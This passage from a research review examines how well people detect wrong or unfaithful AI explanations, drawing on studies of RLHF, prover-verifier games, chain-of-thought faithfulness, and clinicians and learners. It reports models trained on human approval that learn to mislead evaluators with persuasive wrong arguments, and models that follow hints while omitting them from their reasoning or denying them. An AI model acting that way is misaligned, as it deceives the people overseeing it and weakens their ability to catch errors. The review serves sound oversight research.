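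In the first experiment, 122 people saw explanations in the models' usual style. Their area under the ROC curve for telling right answers from wrong ones was between 0.59 and 0.60 for all three models, where 0.5 is guessing. This corresponds to a d′ of only about 0.3. The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better, with areas of about 0.75 to 0.78. The explanations therefore conveyed little of the information in these probabilities about which answers were doubtful.

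The other 179 people saw explanations that varied in length and in how certain they sounded. Long explanations from GPT-3.5 had a median of 115 words and short ones had 34. A third version gave no reasons, only a sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]." People were more confident in answers with longer explanations. But the area under the curve was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the version without reasons, and the statistical analysis gave moderate evidence of no difference between the two. Longer explanations therefore made people more likely to accept answers, whether right or wrong, without making them better at telling which were right.

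Both areas are lower than in the first experiment, partly because the researchers varied the stated certainty independently of whether the answer was right. Participants who took "I am not sure" seriously were therefore often misled. They were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the analysis included only cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence.

The participants also had little relevant knowledge of their own. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Experts might well react differently to a long explanation, since more text gives them more to check.

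A longer explanation usually contains more reasons as well as more words, so either could have raised people's confidence. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) has a similar problem in its comparison of neutral, somewhat persuasive and extremely persuasive explanations. The extremely persuasive versions contained exaggerated and manipulative language, which could have made some readers suspicious and hidden an effect of persuasiveness itself.

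### Training on human approval

In the studies described so far, the models had not been trained on the judgments of the people who evaluated them. But developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, a second model, the reward model, learns to predict those ratings, and the first model is trained to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. If people rate wrong but convincing outputs highly, this training can lead the model to produce more of them.

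*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured people's judgments of a model's output before and after the model was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the reading task, 35 evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to judge the model's answer to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens. They could see the passage, two possible answers and the model's argument for one of them. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own test cases.

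Each task had 250 questions. Evaluators never saw the same question twice and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after training. They rated their confidence that each output was correct, and Wen and colleagues counted only ratings above 50% as acceptance. The team also screened out candidates who agreed blindly with the model or judged carelessly, so a less selective sample might accept more outputs.

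| Task | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after | Judgments that were mistaken, before and after | Change in overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% | +9.4 points |
| Reading, reward model for this task | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% | +6.0 points |
| Programming | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% | +14.3 points |

Training hardly changed how often the outputs were correct, but the false acceptance rate rose by 18 to 24 percentage points. Wen and colleagues calculated this rate only from questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase doesn't come from a change in which questions the model got wrong.

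The other two columns show roughly what happened to correct outputs. Approvals are all the outputs that evaluators accepted, correct or wrong, and mistakes are the wrong outputs they accepted plus the correct ones they rejected. Subtracting mistakes from approvals therefore leaves the correct outputs accepted minus the correct outputs rejected. This difference rose by 2.0 points with the general reward model, fell by 9.6 points with the other one and stayed almost the same for programming, so evaluators accepted correct outputs about as often as before, or less often.

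People became worse at telling correct outputs from wrong ones, instead of becoming readier to accept everything as they did with longer explanations. If they accepted correct outputs as often as before, the rise in false acceptance would lower d′ by about 0.6 for reading with the general reward model and 0.5 for programming.

The evaluators' comments and test cases help explain why. Before training, the model's arguments sometimes shifted from supporting one answer to supporting the other, and evaluators noticed. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent. In one programming problem, a wrong program passed all four of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full test set.

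Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for actual correctness and tested them on 160 of the questions. False acceptance rose much less, which supports their view that the approval-based reward, rather than additional training in general, caused the problem.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll question whether the training was realistic. They reviewed the code and found that the reward models for the reading task never saw the passage, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. The model being trained saw too little of the passage to work out the answer in about 86–88% of cases. In the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

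Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training in one of the three settings, the reading task with the general reward model. They used a newer model, gave both models the full passage and made some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and training no longer increased the model's reward while making it less accurate. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance.

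The critics did not repeat the experiment with people, and their criticism does not change the finding that evaluators accepted more wrong outputs from the trained models. But it weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF produces such models, because a developer would normally give a model enough information to find the right answer. The results are best read as measurements of how people respond to a model that has learned to argue persuasively without learning to answer correctly.

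### Solutions written for checking

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) looked for ways to make correct solutions easier to recognise. They trained models from the GPT-4 family on school maths problems. One model learned only to reach the right answer. Another also learned to write solutions that a much smaller model could confirm. In a second role, it wrote wrong solutions intended to make the smaller model accept them as correct.

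In the main experiment, 75 people had 45 seconds to judge each solution, without scratch paper or a calculator. About half of the solutions each person saw from each model were wrong. The team limited everyone to four hours of work to reduce the effects of practice and fatigue. It collected 15,983 judgments after excluding four people who did no better than chance.

While the first model was being trained only for right answers, its solutions grew longer and eventually became almost unreadable, and people became slower and less accurate at judging them. People became faster and more accurate at judging solutions from the model that wrote for the smaller checker as its training went on. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's and more often correct, though the model trained only for right answers still solved more problems.

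Half of the solutions were wrong, so people could not have raised their accuracy much just by accepting more of them. They probably got better at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. Kirchner and colleagues report accuracy without separating false acceptance from false rejection, so it is unclear how much each changed.

Another problem is that the researchers labelled a solution correct if its final answer was right, but told participants to judge whether the whole solution was valid. A participant who rejected an incoherent solution with a right answer would have been following the instructions but marked wrong. Some of the apparent decline with the first model may therefore come from participants who judged the reasoning well.

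The evidence on misleading solutions is much weaker. It comes from a pilot study in which ten people had one minute per solution. They caught a fairly large share of the wrong solutions, but the share fell in later rounds of training as the errors became subtler. One late example is sound except that it gives 1,150 divided by 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, which raises the answer from three gallons of paint to four.

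Participants saw the rounds in order over about a month, and Kirchner and colleagues warn that learning or fatigue may have affected the results. Learning should have improved accuracy in later rounds, so it can't explain the decline, but fatigue could. The pilot also can't show whether people got worse at telling correct solutions from misleading ones or became more willing to accept any solution, because accuracy on misleading solutions alone measures only how often people reject them.

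### The objection about time limits

Critics can reasonably say that people accept wrong explanations in these experiments because they don't have time to check. An ordinary reader would need about 15 minutes to read a 5,000-token passage, but Wen and colleagues allowed three minutes. The right answers in their reading task came from people who worked without a time limit, so careful readers can find them. Most adults could also find the mistake in the paint problem with a pencil and a few minutes.

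Wen and colleagues checked whether their evaluators had put less effort into judging outputs from the trained model, and found that they had not. In the reading task, evaluators used the full three minutes for both models, and in the programming task they spent 558 seconds per program after training and 540 before. This rules out laziness, but it doesn't answer the objection that evaluators had too little time, since people who use all the available time may have needed more.

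The time limit was the same before and after training, so it can't have caused the rise in false acceptance by itself, but it may have made the rise larger. If an argument's flaw takes three minutes to find before training and ten minutes afterwards, a three-minute limit will produce a big difference in false acceptance that would disappear if people had half an hour.

Experiments without a time limit suggest that time is only part of the explanation. The rates in the table come from different tasks, so they are not directly comparable, but they show that false acceptance can be high even when people have unlimited time.

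| Experiment | Time per item | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues, explanation | No limit, 1.0 minute on average | 65% |
| Si and colleagues, explanation and paragraphs | No limit, 2.7 minutes on average | 57% |
| Wen and colleagues, reading after training | 3 minutes, all used | 65–70% |
| Wen and colleagues, programming after training | 10 minutes, 9.3 used on average | 48% |

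People who saw only ChatGPT's explanation chose to stop after about a minute, and took about as long over wrong explanations as over right ones. More time might not have helped them, since they had nothing to check the explanation against. The group that also had the paragraphs could check the explanation against them, and spent almost three times as long. Its false acceptance rate was eight points lower, but that difference could be due to chance.

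Letting people question the model doesn't necessarily help either. In a small study in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people answered questions with ChatGPT and could ask it follow-up questions, but doing so did not make them more accurate. Their final answer matched ChatGPT's in 33 of the 34 cases where ChatGPT was right and 9 of the 13 where it was wrong.

A time limit can lower the recorded false acceptance rate, depending on how researchers score unfinished items. *HoT* (2025) gave people two minutes to judge a model's reasoning and recorded a timeout as a judgment that the reasoning was incorrect. Under this rule, someone who runs out of time on a wrong solution gets credit for rejecting it. The rule also lowers the hit rate, so people appear more skeptical than they were. Kirchner and colleagues instead told participants to make a guess if they were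 running out of time.

Researchers use time limits to study what will happen when models do work that people cannot fully check. A short limit makes an easy task hard while keeping a reliable answer key. Limits are therefore useful for comparing models or styles of explanation, but the resulting error rates shouldn't be taken as estimates of how often people make mistakes when they check an important answer at their own pace. None of these studies randomly assigned people to different time limits with the same outputs, which would be the direct way to measure how much the limit matters.

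### Flawed reasoning behind a right answer

All the main experiments above scored people against the final answer or verdict. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) instead tested how people judge reasoning. The 195 participants either solved problems or graded someone else's work. The graded work had a right answer with sound reasoning, a right answer with flawed reasoning, or a wrong answer with flawed reasoning.

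People were least accurate when flawed reasoning led to a right answer. They did significantly better when it led to a wrong answer, and better still when both the reasoning and the answer were correct. This means they wrongly accepted flawed reasoning more often when the answer was right. This fits what Yeadon and colleagues found with AI judges, which relied heavily on the answer when looking for errors. Grading took less time than solving, and people graded sound reasoning fastest. They may have been reading until they found a problem, or checking the answer first and reading less carefully once it seemed right.

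If so, experiments that score only answers probably understate how often people accept wrong explanations, because they count accepting a right answer as a success even when its explanation is unsound. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) avoids this problem. Each of its 800 participants read one model's reasoning about a moral scenario, said whether it contained an error, and separately rated how much they agreed with the conclusion and trusted the response. Participants had no short deadline and took a median of 6.8 minutes. With separate questions, researchers can distinguish people who noticed a flaw but agreed anyway from those who missed it. Moral scenarios are awkward for this purpose, though, because a participant may agree with a conclusion for reasons unrelated to the model's explanation.

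## Can readers tell whether written reasoning reflects what the model did?

A careful reader can check that each step of a model's reasoning is true and follows from the one before it. The reader also has to know what influenced the answer to judge whether the reasoning is faithful, and the text may leave that out.

### Influences that the text omits

Suppose a multiple-choice question includes a remark that an expert thinks the answer is B. The model writes a sound derivation that ends in B and never mentions the expert. The omission is harmless if the model would have chosen B anyway, but if it would otherwise have chosen C, the derivation leaves out the main cause of the answer. The text could be identical in both cases, so even a careful reader could not tell which had happened.

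Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) tested for such omissions in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by suggesting a wrong answer in some prompts and reordering the answer options in others. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) reports that these cues could change a model's answer without a corresponding change in its stated reasoning. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) applied a similar test to models that reason at length before answering. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) summarises the two studies as showing that models often follow a hint without mentioning it. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports that some reasoning models have even denied seeing a hint that they used.

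Readers who see only a model's final answer can miss influences that its reasoning mentions. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examined 10,506 cases in which 12 open-weight models followed a misleading hint instead of giving the right answer. In 11.8% of them, neither the reasoning nor the final answer mentioned the hint, but the final answer alone left it out in more than half.

Even deciding whether a text mentions a hint takes some judgment. *Lie to Me* (2026) used two automated methods to classify the same kind of reasoning. One rated 69.7% of it as faithful and the other 82.6%, and they disagreed most about hints that appealed to the model's tendency to please. A mention is also weak evidence that the reasoning is faithful, because a model can write that it is setting aside an expert's opinion and still follow it.

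### Which earlier step mattered

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg tested whether people can identify which earlier sentence in a model's reasoning influenced a later one. They recruited 80 people with at least a bachelor's degree, who each answered 50 questions. Each question showed a school maths problem and a model's reasoning up to a highlighted target sentence. The researchers marked four earlier sentences, and participants picked the one whose removal would make the model write a different target sentence. As a hint, participants saw how the new sentence would begin. Exactly one option was correct, so guessing would have scored 25%.

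To build the answer key, the researchers deleted one earlier sentence at a time, kept the others and had the model write the target sentence again. They turned off random variation in the model's output, so only the deletion could cause a change. Another model then rated how similar the old and new sentences were, and the researchers kept only clear cases of change or no change.

Participants averaged 29.0%, and the best scored 48%. Neither taking longer nor being familiar with reasoning texts made a significant difference. On 25 questions, at least half the participants chose the same option, but that option was correct only 40% of the time (the abstract gives 42%, which isn't possible with 25 questions). People therefore shared an impression of how the reasoning worked, but it was usually wrong. They scored 37.8% on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 but only 20.9% on reasoning from Qwen3-32B,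 which is below chance, so some of Qwen's unimportant sentences must have looked important to them.

Some of the questions show why the task was so hard. In one problem, Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle, which has 20. The target sentence multiplies 4 by 20, and readers most often chose an earlier sentence saying that Charleston has four times as many. Deleting that sentence made no difference, probably because the model repeats the fact just before the target. The correct option was "Seattle has 20 sheep." In another question, the target was "Wait, is that right?" and the sentence that mattered was "Okay, let's see."

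Someone could miss that last connection and still understand how the model solved the problem. The experiment shows that people are poor at predicting which deletions will change the next sentence. It is weaker evidence about whether they can tell which steps led to the final answer, because these problems were easy for the models, which might have reached the same answer after any of the deletions.

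Du and colleagues measured how much each step of a model's reasoning affected its final answer. They cut off the reasoning after each step, had the model finish it 50 times and calculated the share of completions that reached the original answer. A step's importance is how much adding it changes that share. In one geometry problem, two steps began by suggesting that the model might have made an error. One had no effect, while the other raised the share from about 52% to about 94% because it uncovered a wrong sign in the position of a point.

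The readers in this study were AI models, not people. Capable models picked out the important steps better than a simple baseline, but scored well below the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Extra training helped a lot when the final answer was wrong and much less when it was right.

This measure also has a flaw, because the model can replace a missing step when it finishes the reasoning again. A necessary calculation may therefore count as unimportant because the model would nearly always have done it anyway. A reader who calls that calculation essential is not clearly mistaken, so a fair question has to specify which kind of importance readers should judge.

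### Experts who judge by reading

For *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), two experts labeled more than 1,000 pieces of reasoning as faithful or unfaithful. The experts could not observe how the models reached their answers, so they looked for signs in the text, such as skipped steps or one-sided use of evidence. They discussed disagreements and discarded cases they couldn't resolve. Their final agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.81 to 0.97 depending on the subject.

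Agreement alone doesn't show that the criteria identify unfaithful reasoning. Levy and colleagues' participants also agreed with each other on many questions they got wrong.

The benchmark's own results raise the same doubt. The team compared the experts' labels with the results of several automated methods. One method inserted a mistake into the reasoning and checked whether the model's answer changed, and another had an AI judge read the whole text. The judge matched the experts better in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and subject. The judge may be good at detecting unfaithfulness, or it may only respond to the same features of the text as the experts. Shen and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether these features correspond to what happens inside the model.

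Readers can answer the narrower question of whether a model's reasoning follows the plan it has just written, because they can compare the two texts directly. In *ReFIne* (2025), four annotators judged that 92% of the reasoning texts from a specially trained model closely followed their plans. But even when the reasoning closely follows the plan, something else may have determined the model's answer.

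Lay readers' impressions are even less reliable. Palod and colleagues asked participants whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. Participants said yes for 56.5% of the reasoning texts that the model had produced before answering, and for 83.0% of the one-sided explanations that a different model wrote afterwards. The original reasoning may not have been faithful either, but the other model was justifying an answer it hadn't produced.

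Comparing responses side by side may make people more critical. In *Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024), people tended to trust answers regardless of the kind of explanation given, but false explanations lowered their trust when they ranked several responses. However, they may have noticed that the explanations were untrue, which is a judgment of soundness rather than of whether the explanations reflected what the model did.

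### Predicting answers to altered questions

An explanation that describes how a model makes decisions should help people predict what the model will do when the question changes. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) tested this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*. In one example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to answer that pork belly is also hard to find there, but it gave the opposite answer.

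Participants saw a yes/no question with the model's answer and explanation, then an altered version of the question. Using common knowledge to fill gaps, they judged whether the explanation implied an answer to the new question and, if so, which one. The researchers excluded questions for which it implied no answer. On the rest, participants' predictions matched GPT-3.5's answers about 77% of the time and GPT-4's between 81% and 84% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Reasoning written before the answer was no more useful than an explanation written afterwards. No group made predictions without explanations, so we can't tell how much the explanations helped.

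People also rated how plausible the explanations were, based on their factual accuracy and coherence. These ratings had almost no correlation with how well an explanation predicted the model's answers (0.012, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). Different people's plausibility ratings correlated at 0.388, so Chen and colleagues argue that noisy ratings can't explain the result. But they tested each explanation on only a few usable questions, so their measure of predictive value was also noisy, which could have hidden a modest relationship. Still, the finding gives no reason to think that the explanations people find most convincing are the best guide to a model's behaviour.

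Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, added the missing comparison by having 28 participants predict GPT-4's answers to altered questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which could be due to chance. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people predict the model, but they have much stronger evidence that explanations make people more confident.

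AI judges gained more from the same kind of explanations than people did, about 15 percentage points for a stronger judge and 30 for a weaker one. Results from AI judges may therefore exaggerate how much people would learn.

### Evidence for a fair test

To judge whether the expert's remark influenced the model, participants need to see repeated runs without it, because a model can give different answers to the same question. Suppose, as an invented example, that the model chooses B in 45 of 50 runs with the remark and in 5 of 50 without it. The remark then accounts for most of the B answers, and reasoning that never mentions it leaves out a major cause. If the model instead chooses B in 44 of 50 runs without the remark, the omission hardly matters. Even in the first case, about one in nine of the B answers would probably have occurred anyway, so repeated runs can't show for certain what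 caused any one answer.

A recognition task could include both kinds of case, matched so that the written reasoning is equally sound and fluent. One group would see only the question and the reasoning, a second would also see the results of the repeated runs, and a third would see the results without the reasoning. The first group's d′ would measure how well people can tell the two kinds of case apart from reading alone. Comparing the other two groups would show whether the reasoning helps people who already have evidence about the model's behaviour.

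Changing the question can reveal problems that no one could find in a single explanation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* describes a dilemma in which four men will die if a vehicle continues straight and four women will die if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve, which casts doubt on its first explanation even though that explanation is coherent.

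The same study found that random variation in the models' answers explains only some of the mismatches. The researchers ran two models repeatedly and used the variation in their answers to calculate how well a perfect predictor could do. For Qwen3-32B, explanations produced 35.6% of the possible improvement in predictions, while random variation limited a perfect predictor to 77.8%. For a Gemma model, the figures were 34.9% and 91.0%.

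Researchers can also change the reasoning itself. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* describes four such tests: asking for an answer without the reasoning, inserting a mistake, paraphrasing the text, and replacing it with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same without the reasoning, the model may not have needed it. The result of inserting a mistake is harder to interpret, because a model that keeps its answer may not have used the text or may have corrected the mistake.

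The model's internal activity is another source of evidence. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) compares how information develops across a model's layers with how it appears in the written reasoning. Participants couldn't interpret such data unaided, but researchers might use it to build an answer key after checking the method on models whose workings they know.

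Tests with hints are becoming less useful because newer models follow misleading hints less often. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* therefore recommends changing relevant facts, such as a patient's age, since these should affect even a very capable model's answer.

### The case for incomplete reasoning

An explanation that omits one influence can still be accurate about the rest. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. For example, a model might use its written derivation to rule out A and D, then choose B over C because of a hint from an expert. The derivation would omit the hint but still describe how the model ruled out A and D.

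Written reasoning is also more likely to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer. Du and colleagues cite earlier work that found this, and their own results fit it. On hard competition problems, nearly every response contained at least one step that clearly changed the chance of reaching the final answer, while responses to easier problems more often had no such step. A reader may therefore learn more about the model from a long calculation than from its reasons for a loan decision, which it might have been able to make without writing anything.

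The study of GPT-5.2 and other models also found that explanations contain some information specific to the model that wrote them, so a plausible explanation from another model does not work quite as well. The study replaced each model's explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer. The original explanations had a small advantage, producing between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points more of the possible improvement in predictions. For the GPT-5 family, a model's own explanations produced 35.9% of the possible improvement, compared with 31.7% for explanations from other families.

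Faithfulness hardly matters for some purposes. Lim and colleagues ask whether reasoning texts help people check answers, and explicitly do not treat the texts as records of a model's computation. They found that simple chains of thought helped more than the plans and subproblems that participants preferred. Someone checking a sum can use a sound derivation even if the model reached its answer another way. But a lender checking whether a model used an applicant's race can't rely on a sound derivation, because it may not reflect what the model did.

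*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) treats unfaithful reasoning as a problem for researchers to fix rather than a reason to stop studying reasoning texts, but says that anyone who uses these texts as evidence should test whether they represent the model's decision process. Such tests are needed even when average results are good. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, explanations were useful on average for every model, yet about 6% to 15% of them, depending on the model, led all five AI predictors to the wrong answer.

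## Studies with professionals and learners

In most of the experiments so far, participants knew little about the subject. A radiologist or an experienced birdwatcher can compare an explanation with what they already know, so they may be harder to mislead. Students, however, may learn a wrong explanation and rely on it later.

### Birdwatchers and novices

*The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues, 2023) varied the correctness of the AI's advice and of its explanation separately. Each of the 136 participants identified 12 birds from photographs, first alone and then after seeing the AI's identification and explanation. Each participant saw three birds for each combination of correct or incorrect advice and correct or incorrect explanation. For some participants the explanation was a one-sentence description of the bird, and for others it was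 the three training photographs that most resembled it. A short test sorted the participants into 83 experts, who averaged 84% on it, and 53 non-experts, who averaged 39%.

The researchers called an explanation correct if it fitted the species the AI had named, even when that species was wrong. A wrong description contained a false detail about the named species, and a wrong set of photographs included at least two birds of other species. Some wrong explanations pointed to the bird's true species. When the AI called a Tennessee warbler an orange-crowned warbler, for example, all three photographs showed Tennessee warblers.

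The AI was right on half of the birds, so someone who always followed it would have scored 50%. With the AI's help, experts improved from 48% to 57% with descriptions and from 46% to 55% with photographs. Non-experts improved far more, from 6% to 46% and from 8% to 43%, but still scored lower than the AI alone.

Wrong explanations lowered non-experts' accuracy from 49% to 43% with descriptions and from 49% to 37% with photographs. Non-experts could identify very few birds unaided, so almost all of their correct answers must have come from following correct advice. On that assumption, they followed about 99% of the correct advice when the photographs matched the named species, and about 73% when the photographs didn't.

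Morrison and colleagues call this deception because wrong explanations turned people away from correct advice. But in 90% of these cases the three photographs showed a mixture of species, which is a good reason to doubt an identification. Some of the people counted as deceived may have correctly recognised that the explanation was wrong.

Experts were more easily misled when the photographs matched the AI's wrong answer. The researchers scored how well people held on to a correct identification after the AI gave a wrong one. Experts scored 0.29 when all the photographs showed the species the AI had named, and 0.57 when they did not. When the explanation was a description, its correctness made no significant difference to this score. Confident or cautious wording, such as "definitely" or "might be", had no significant effect with either kind of explanation.

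### Learning from wrong explanations

Spitzer and colleagues always gave participants correct advice and varied only the explanation. Four groups of 40 lay people classified photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Each person classified six photographs alone, then twelve with the help assigned to their group, then six more alone. GPT-4o supplied the labels and explanations. The wrong explanations mentioned features visible in the photograph but attributed them to the wrong style.

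| Help in the middle stage | Alone, before | With help | Alone, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.2% | 60.8% | 51.3% |
| Label only | 51.7% | 87.9% | 65.4% |
| Label and correct explanation | 58.8% | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| Label and wrong explanation | 52.1% | 86.0% | 63.3% |

The paper concludes that wrong explanations impair people's later unaided work, but its results support this only weakly. In the final stage, people who had seen wrong explanations scored 9.2 points lower than those who had seen correct ones, a difference that could be due to chance (p = .085). They had started 6.7 points lower, so most of the gap existed before anyone saw an explanation. The group that saw wrong explanations improved by about 11 points over the experiment, compared with about 14 for the other two groups that had help.

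There is somewhat better evidence that wrong explanations affected what people understood. At the end, participants described each style in their own words, and a language model scored the descriptions. The group with wrong explanations averaged 54.6%, significantly below the group that had seen only labels (62.4%) but not significantly different from the group with correct explanations (60.0%) or the group without help (57.2%). People may have learned to recognise the styles from the labels while picking up false ideas about what distinguishes them. The session took about 15 minutes, so it is weak evidence about someone who studies with an AI for months.

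Wrong advice can cause a different kind of lasting harm. Spitzer and colleagues cite a medical diagnosis experiment by Vicente and Matute in which people adopted an AI's pattern of errors and became worse at doing the task themselves.

While they had help, people with wrong explanations were significantly less accurate than people with correct ones, but only about two points less accurate than people with labels alone. All the labels were right, so every rejected label counted as a mistake. Participants could check the explanation against a reference sheet on the three styles. Someone who read carefully enough to notice that the explanation described Georgian architecture, and so rejected the label "Art Deco", would have been marked wrong.

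Cabitza and colleagues also attached wrong explanations to right answers. They had 22 master's students in artificial intelligence solve 19 logic puzzles with a simulated chatbot. The chatbot gave 13 right answers, six of them with misleading explanations. Its first nine answers were all right, to build trust. Students were significantly less accurate when a right answer came with a misleading explanation than with a correct one, although the puzzles with misleading explanations were easier on average.

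The students' confidence did not differ significantly between the two conditions. Cabitza and colleagues take this as evidence that the students didn't realise they were being misled. But students who spotted the false reason and confidently chose another answer would produce the same result. The researchers also found that misleading explanations harmed the weakest students more than the strongest. They appear to have grouped students by their accuracy in the experiment itself, so students whom the explanations misled were more likely to count as weak.

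*AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of how people evaluate tutoring with an AI's help, describes earlier work in which most participants tried to reconcile a flawed explanation with a correct decision instead of doubting the decision. They were more likely to question the AI when a visual explanation and a written one conflicted. Baer and colleagues cite studies in which even incorrect explanations increased trust, and others in which nonsensical or inaccurate explanations reduced it.

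### Clinicians

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether image explanations help clinicians cope with a systematically biased model. The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, reports that 226 clinicians saw the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without. The participants were doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure and assessed each for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

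Clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4% from baseline with a standard model and its explanations, and fell by 11.3% with biased predictions, according to a summary by Patient Safety Learning (2023), a British charity. Explanations did not reduce the harm. As in the experiments with planted faults, clinicians may have overlooked evidence of the bias, or seen it without understanding what it meant. Jabbour told Michigan Medicine that developers need better tools for explaining a model's decisions in a way clinicians can understand. That is plausible, but diagnostic accuracy alone can't show where the explanations failed.

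Another experiment tested two types of explanation for chest X-ray diagnoses on 132 radiologists and 88 doctors in internal or emergency medicine. Some saw a box drawn around the part of the X-ray that had supposedly led to the diagnosis. Others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested condition beside the patient's own. Experienced radiologists prepared both types to imitate a good AI system. Each doctor diagnosed eight cases, six with correct advice and two with incorrect.

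| Explanation | Right diagnosis after right advice | Right diagnosis after wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Box on the X-ray | 92.8% | 23.6% |
| Typical X-ray for comparison | 85.3% | 26.1% |

After wrong advice, about three-quarters of the final diagnoses were wrong. Some doctors may have rejected the advice and made a different mistake, so the share who accepted it could be lower. Everyone received advice with an explanation, so the experiment can't show how many would have missed the diagnosis anyway. At least one case was hard even with correct advice, since only 46% of doctors with the comparison image and 64% of those with the box identified a broken rib.

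Boxes also led doctors to agree with the AI sooner, whether it was right or wrong. If every wrong diagnosis after wrong advice counts as acceptance, the response bias c was about −1.09 with boxes and −0.84 with comparison images, and the sensitivity d′ was about 0.74 with boxes and 0.41 with comparison images. Boxes may have made doctors readier to accept advice and somewhat better at telling right advice from wrong, but the difference in d′ is only about twice its standard error, even assuming that all the judgments were independent.

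Explanations sometimes help doctors. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Their balanced accuracy was 83.8% with an explainable AI and 79.1% with one that gave no explanations. Both groups detected 90.4% of the disease, so the improvement must have come from a lower rate of false alarms on healthy X-rays, roughly 23% compared with 32%.

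*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They scored 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. Adding the heatmap did not significantly improve their scores. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

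Whether an explanation helps people catch an error also depends on the kind of error. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a study of cancer staging, interviews suggested that one type of explanation helped users check individual lesions but not the logic the AI had used to classify the cancer. A doctor could therefore confirm that every marked lesion was real but miss a mistake in the stage.

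### What the participants were asked

Most of these studies infer acceptance of an explanation from the participant's final decision. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* does this even though its explanations were deliberately wrong. The researchers shuffled the reasons for an AI's insulin doses in ten cases, had experts remove any combination that might be plausible, and did not tell the doctors about the shuffling. They measured the doctors' confidence and the accuracy of their doses.

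*Explaining graph convolutional network predictions for clinicians* asked specialists directly whether an AI's predictions and the reasons for them were correct. The specialists saw five cases in which the AI had correctly identified Alzheimer's disease, mild cognitive impairment or normal cognition. In 71% of their responses, they judged both the prediction and the reasons correct. In 14%, they accepted the prediction but rejected the reasons, which asking only for a diagnosis would not have revealed. But the researchers had no answer key for the reasons and included no wrong predictions, so a false acceptance rate can't be calculated from these figures.

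| Study | Participants | What they judged | Deliberately included wrong explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morrison and colleagues | Birdwatchers and novices | The species | Yes |
| Spitzer and colleagues | Lay people | The architectural style | Yes |
| Cabitza and colleagues | Students | The puzzle's answer and their own confidence | Yes |
| Jabbour and colleagues | Clinicians | The diagnosis | No, the model was biased |
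| Chest X-ray experiment | Doctors | The diagnosis and the advice's usefulness | No, some supported wrong advice |
| Insulin study | Doctors | The dose and their own confidence | Yes |
| Alzheimer's study | Specialists | The AI's diagnosis and its reasons | No |

Final decisions are an especially poor measure of whether novices notice errors. A novice may correctly suspect that the AI has named the wrong warbler without knowing which warbler it is. Their final answer will be wrong whether they follow the AI or not, so it won't show that they noticed the error. An expert with the same suspicion can supply the right name. Part of the difference between experts' and novices' final decisions may therefore come from their ability to correct mistakes rather than recognise them.

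### What expertise changes

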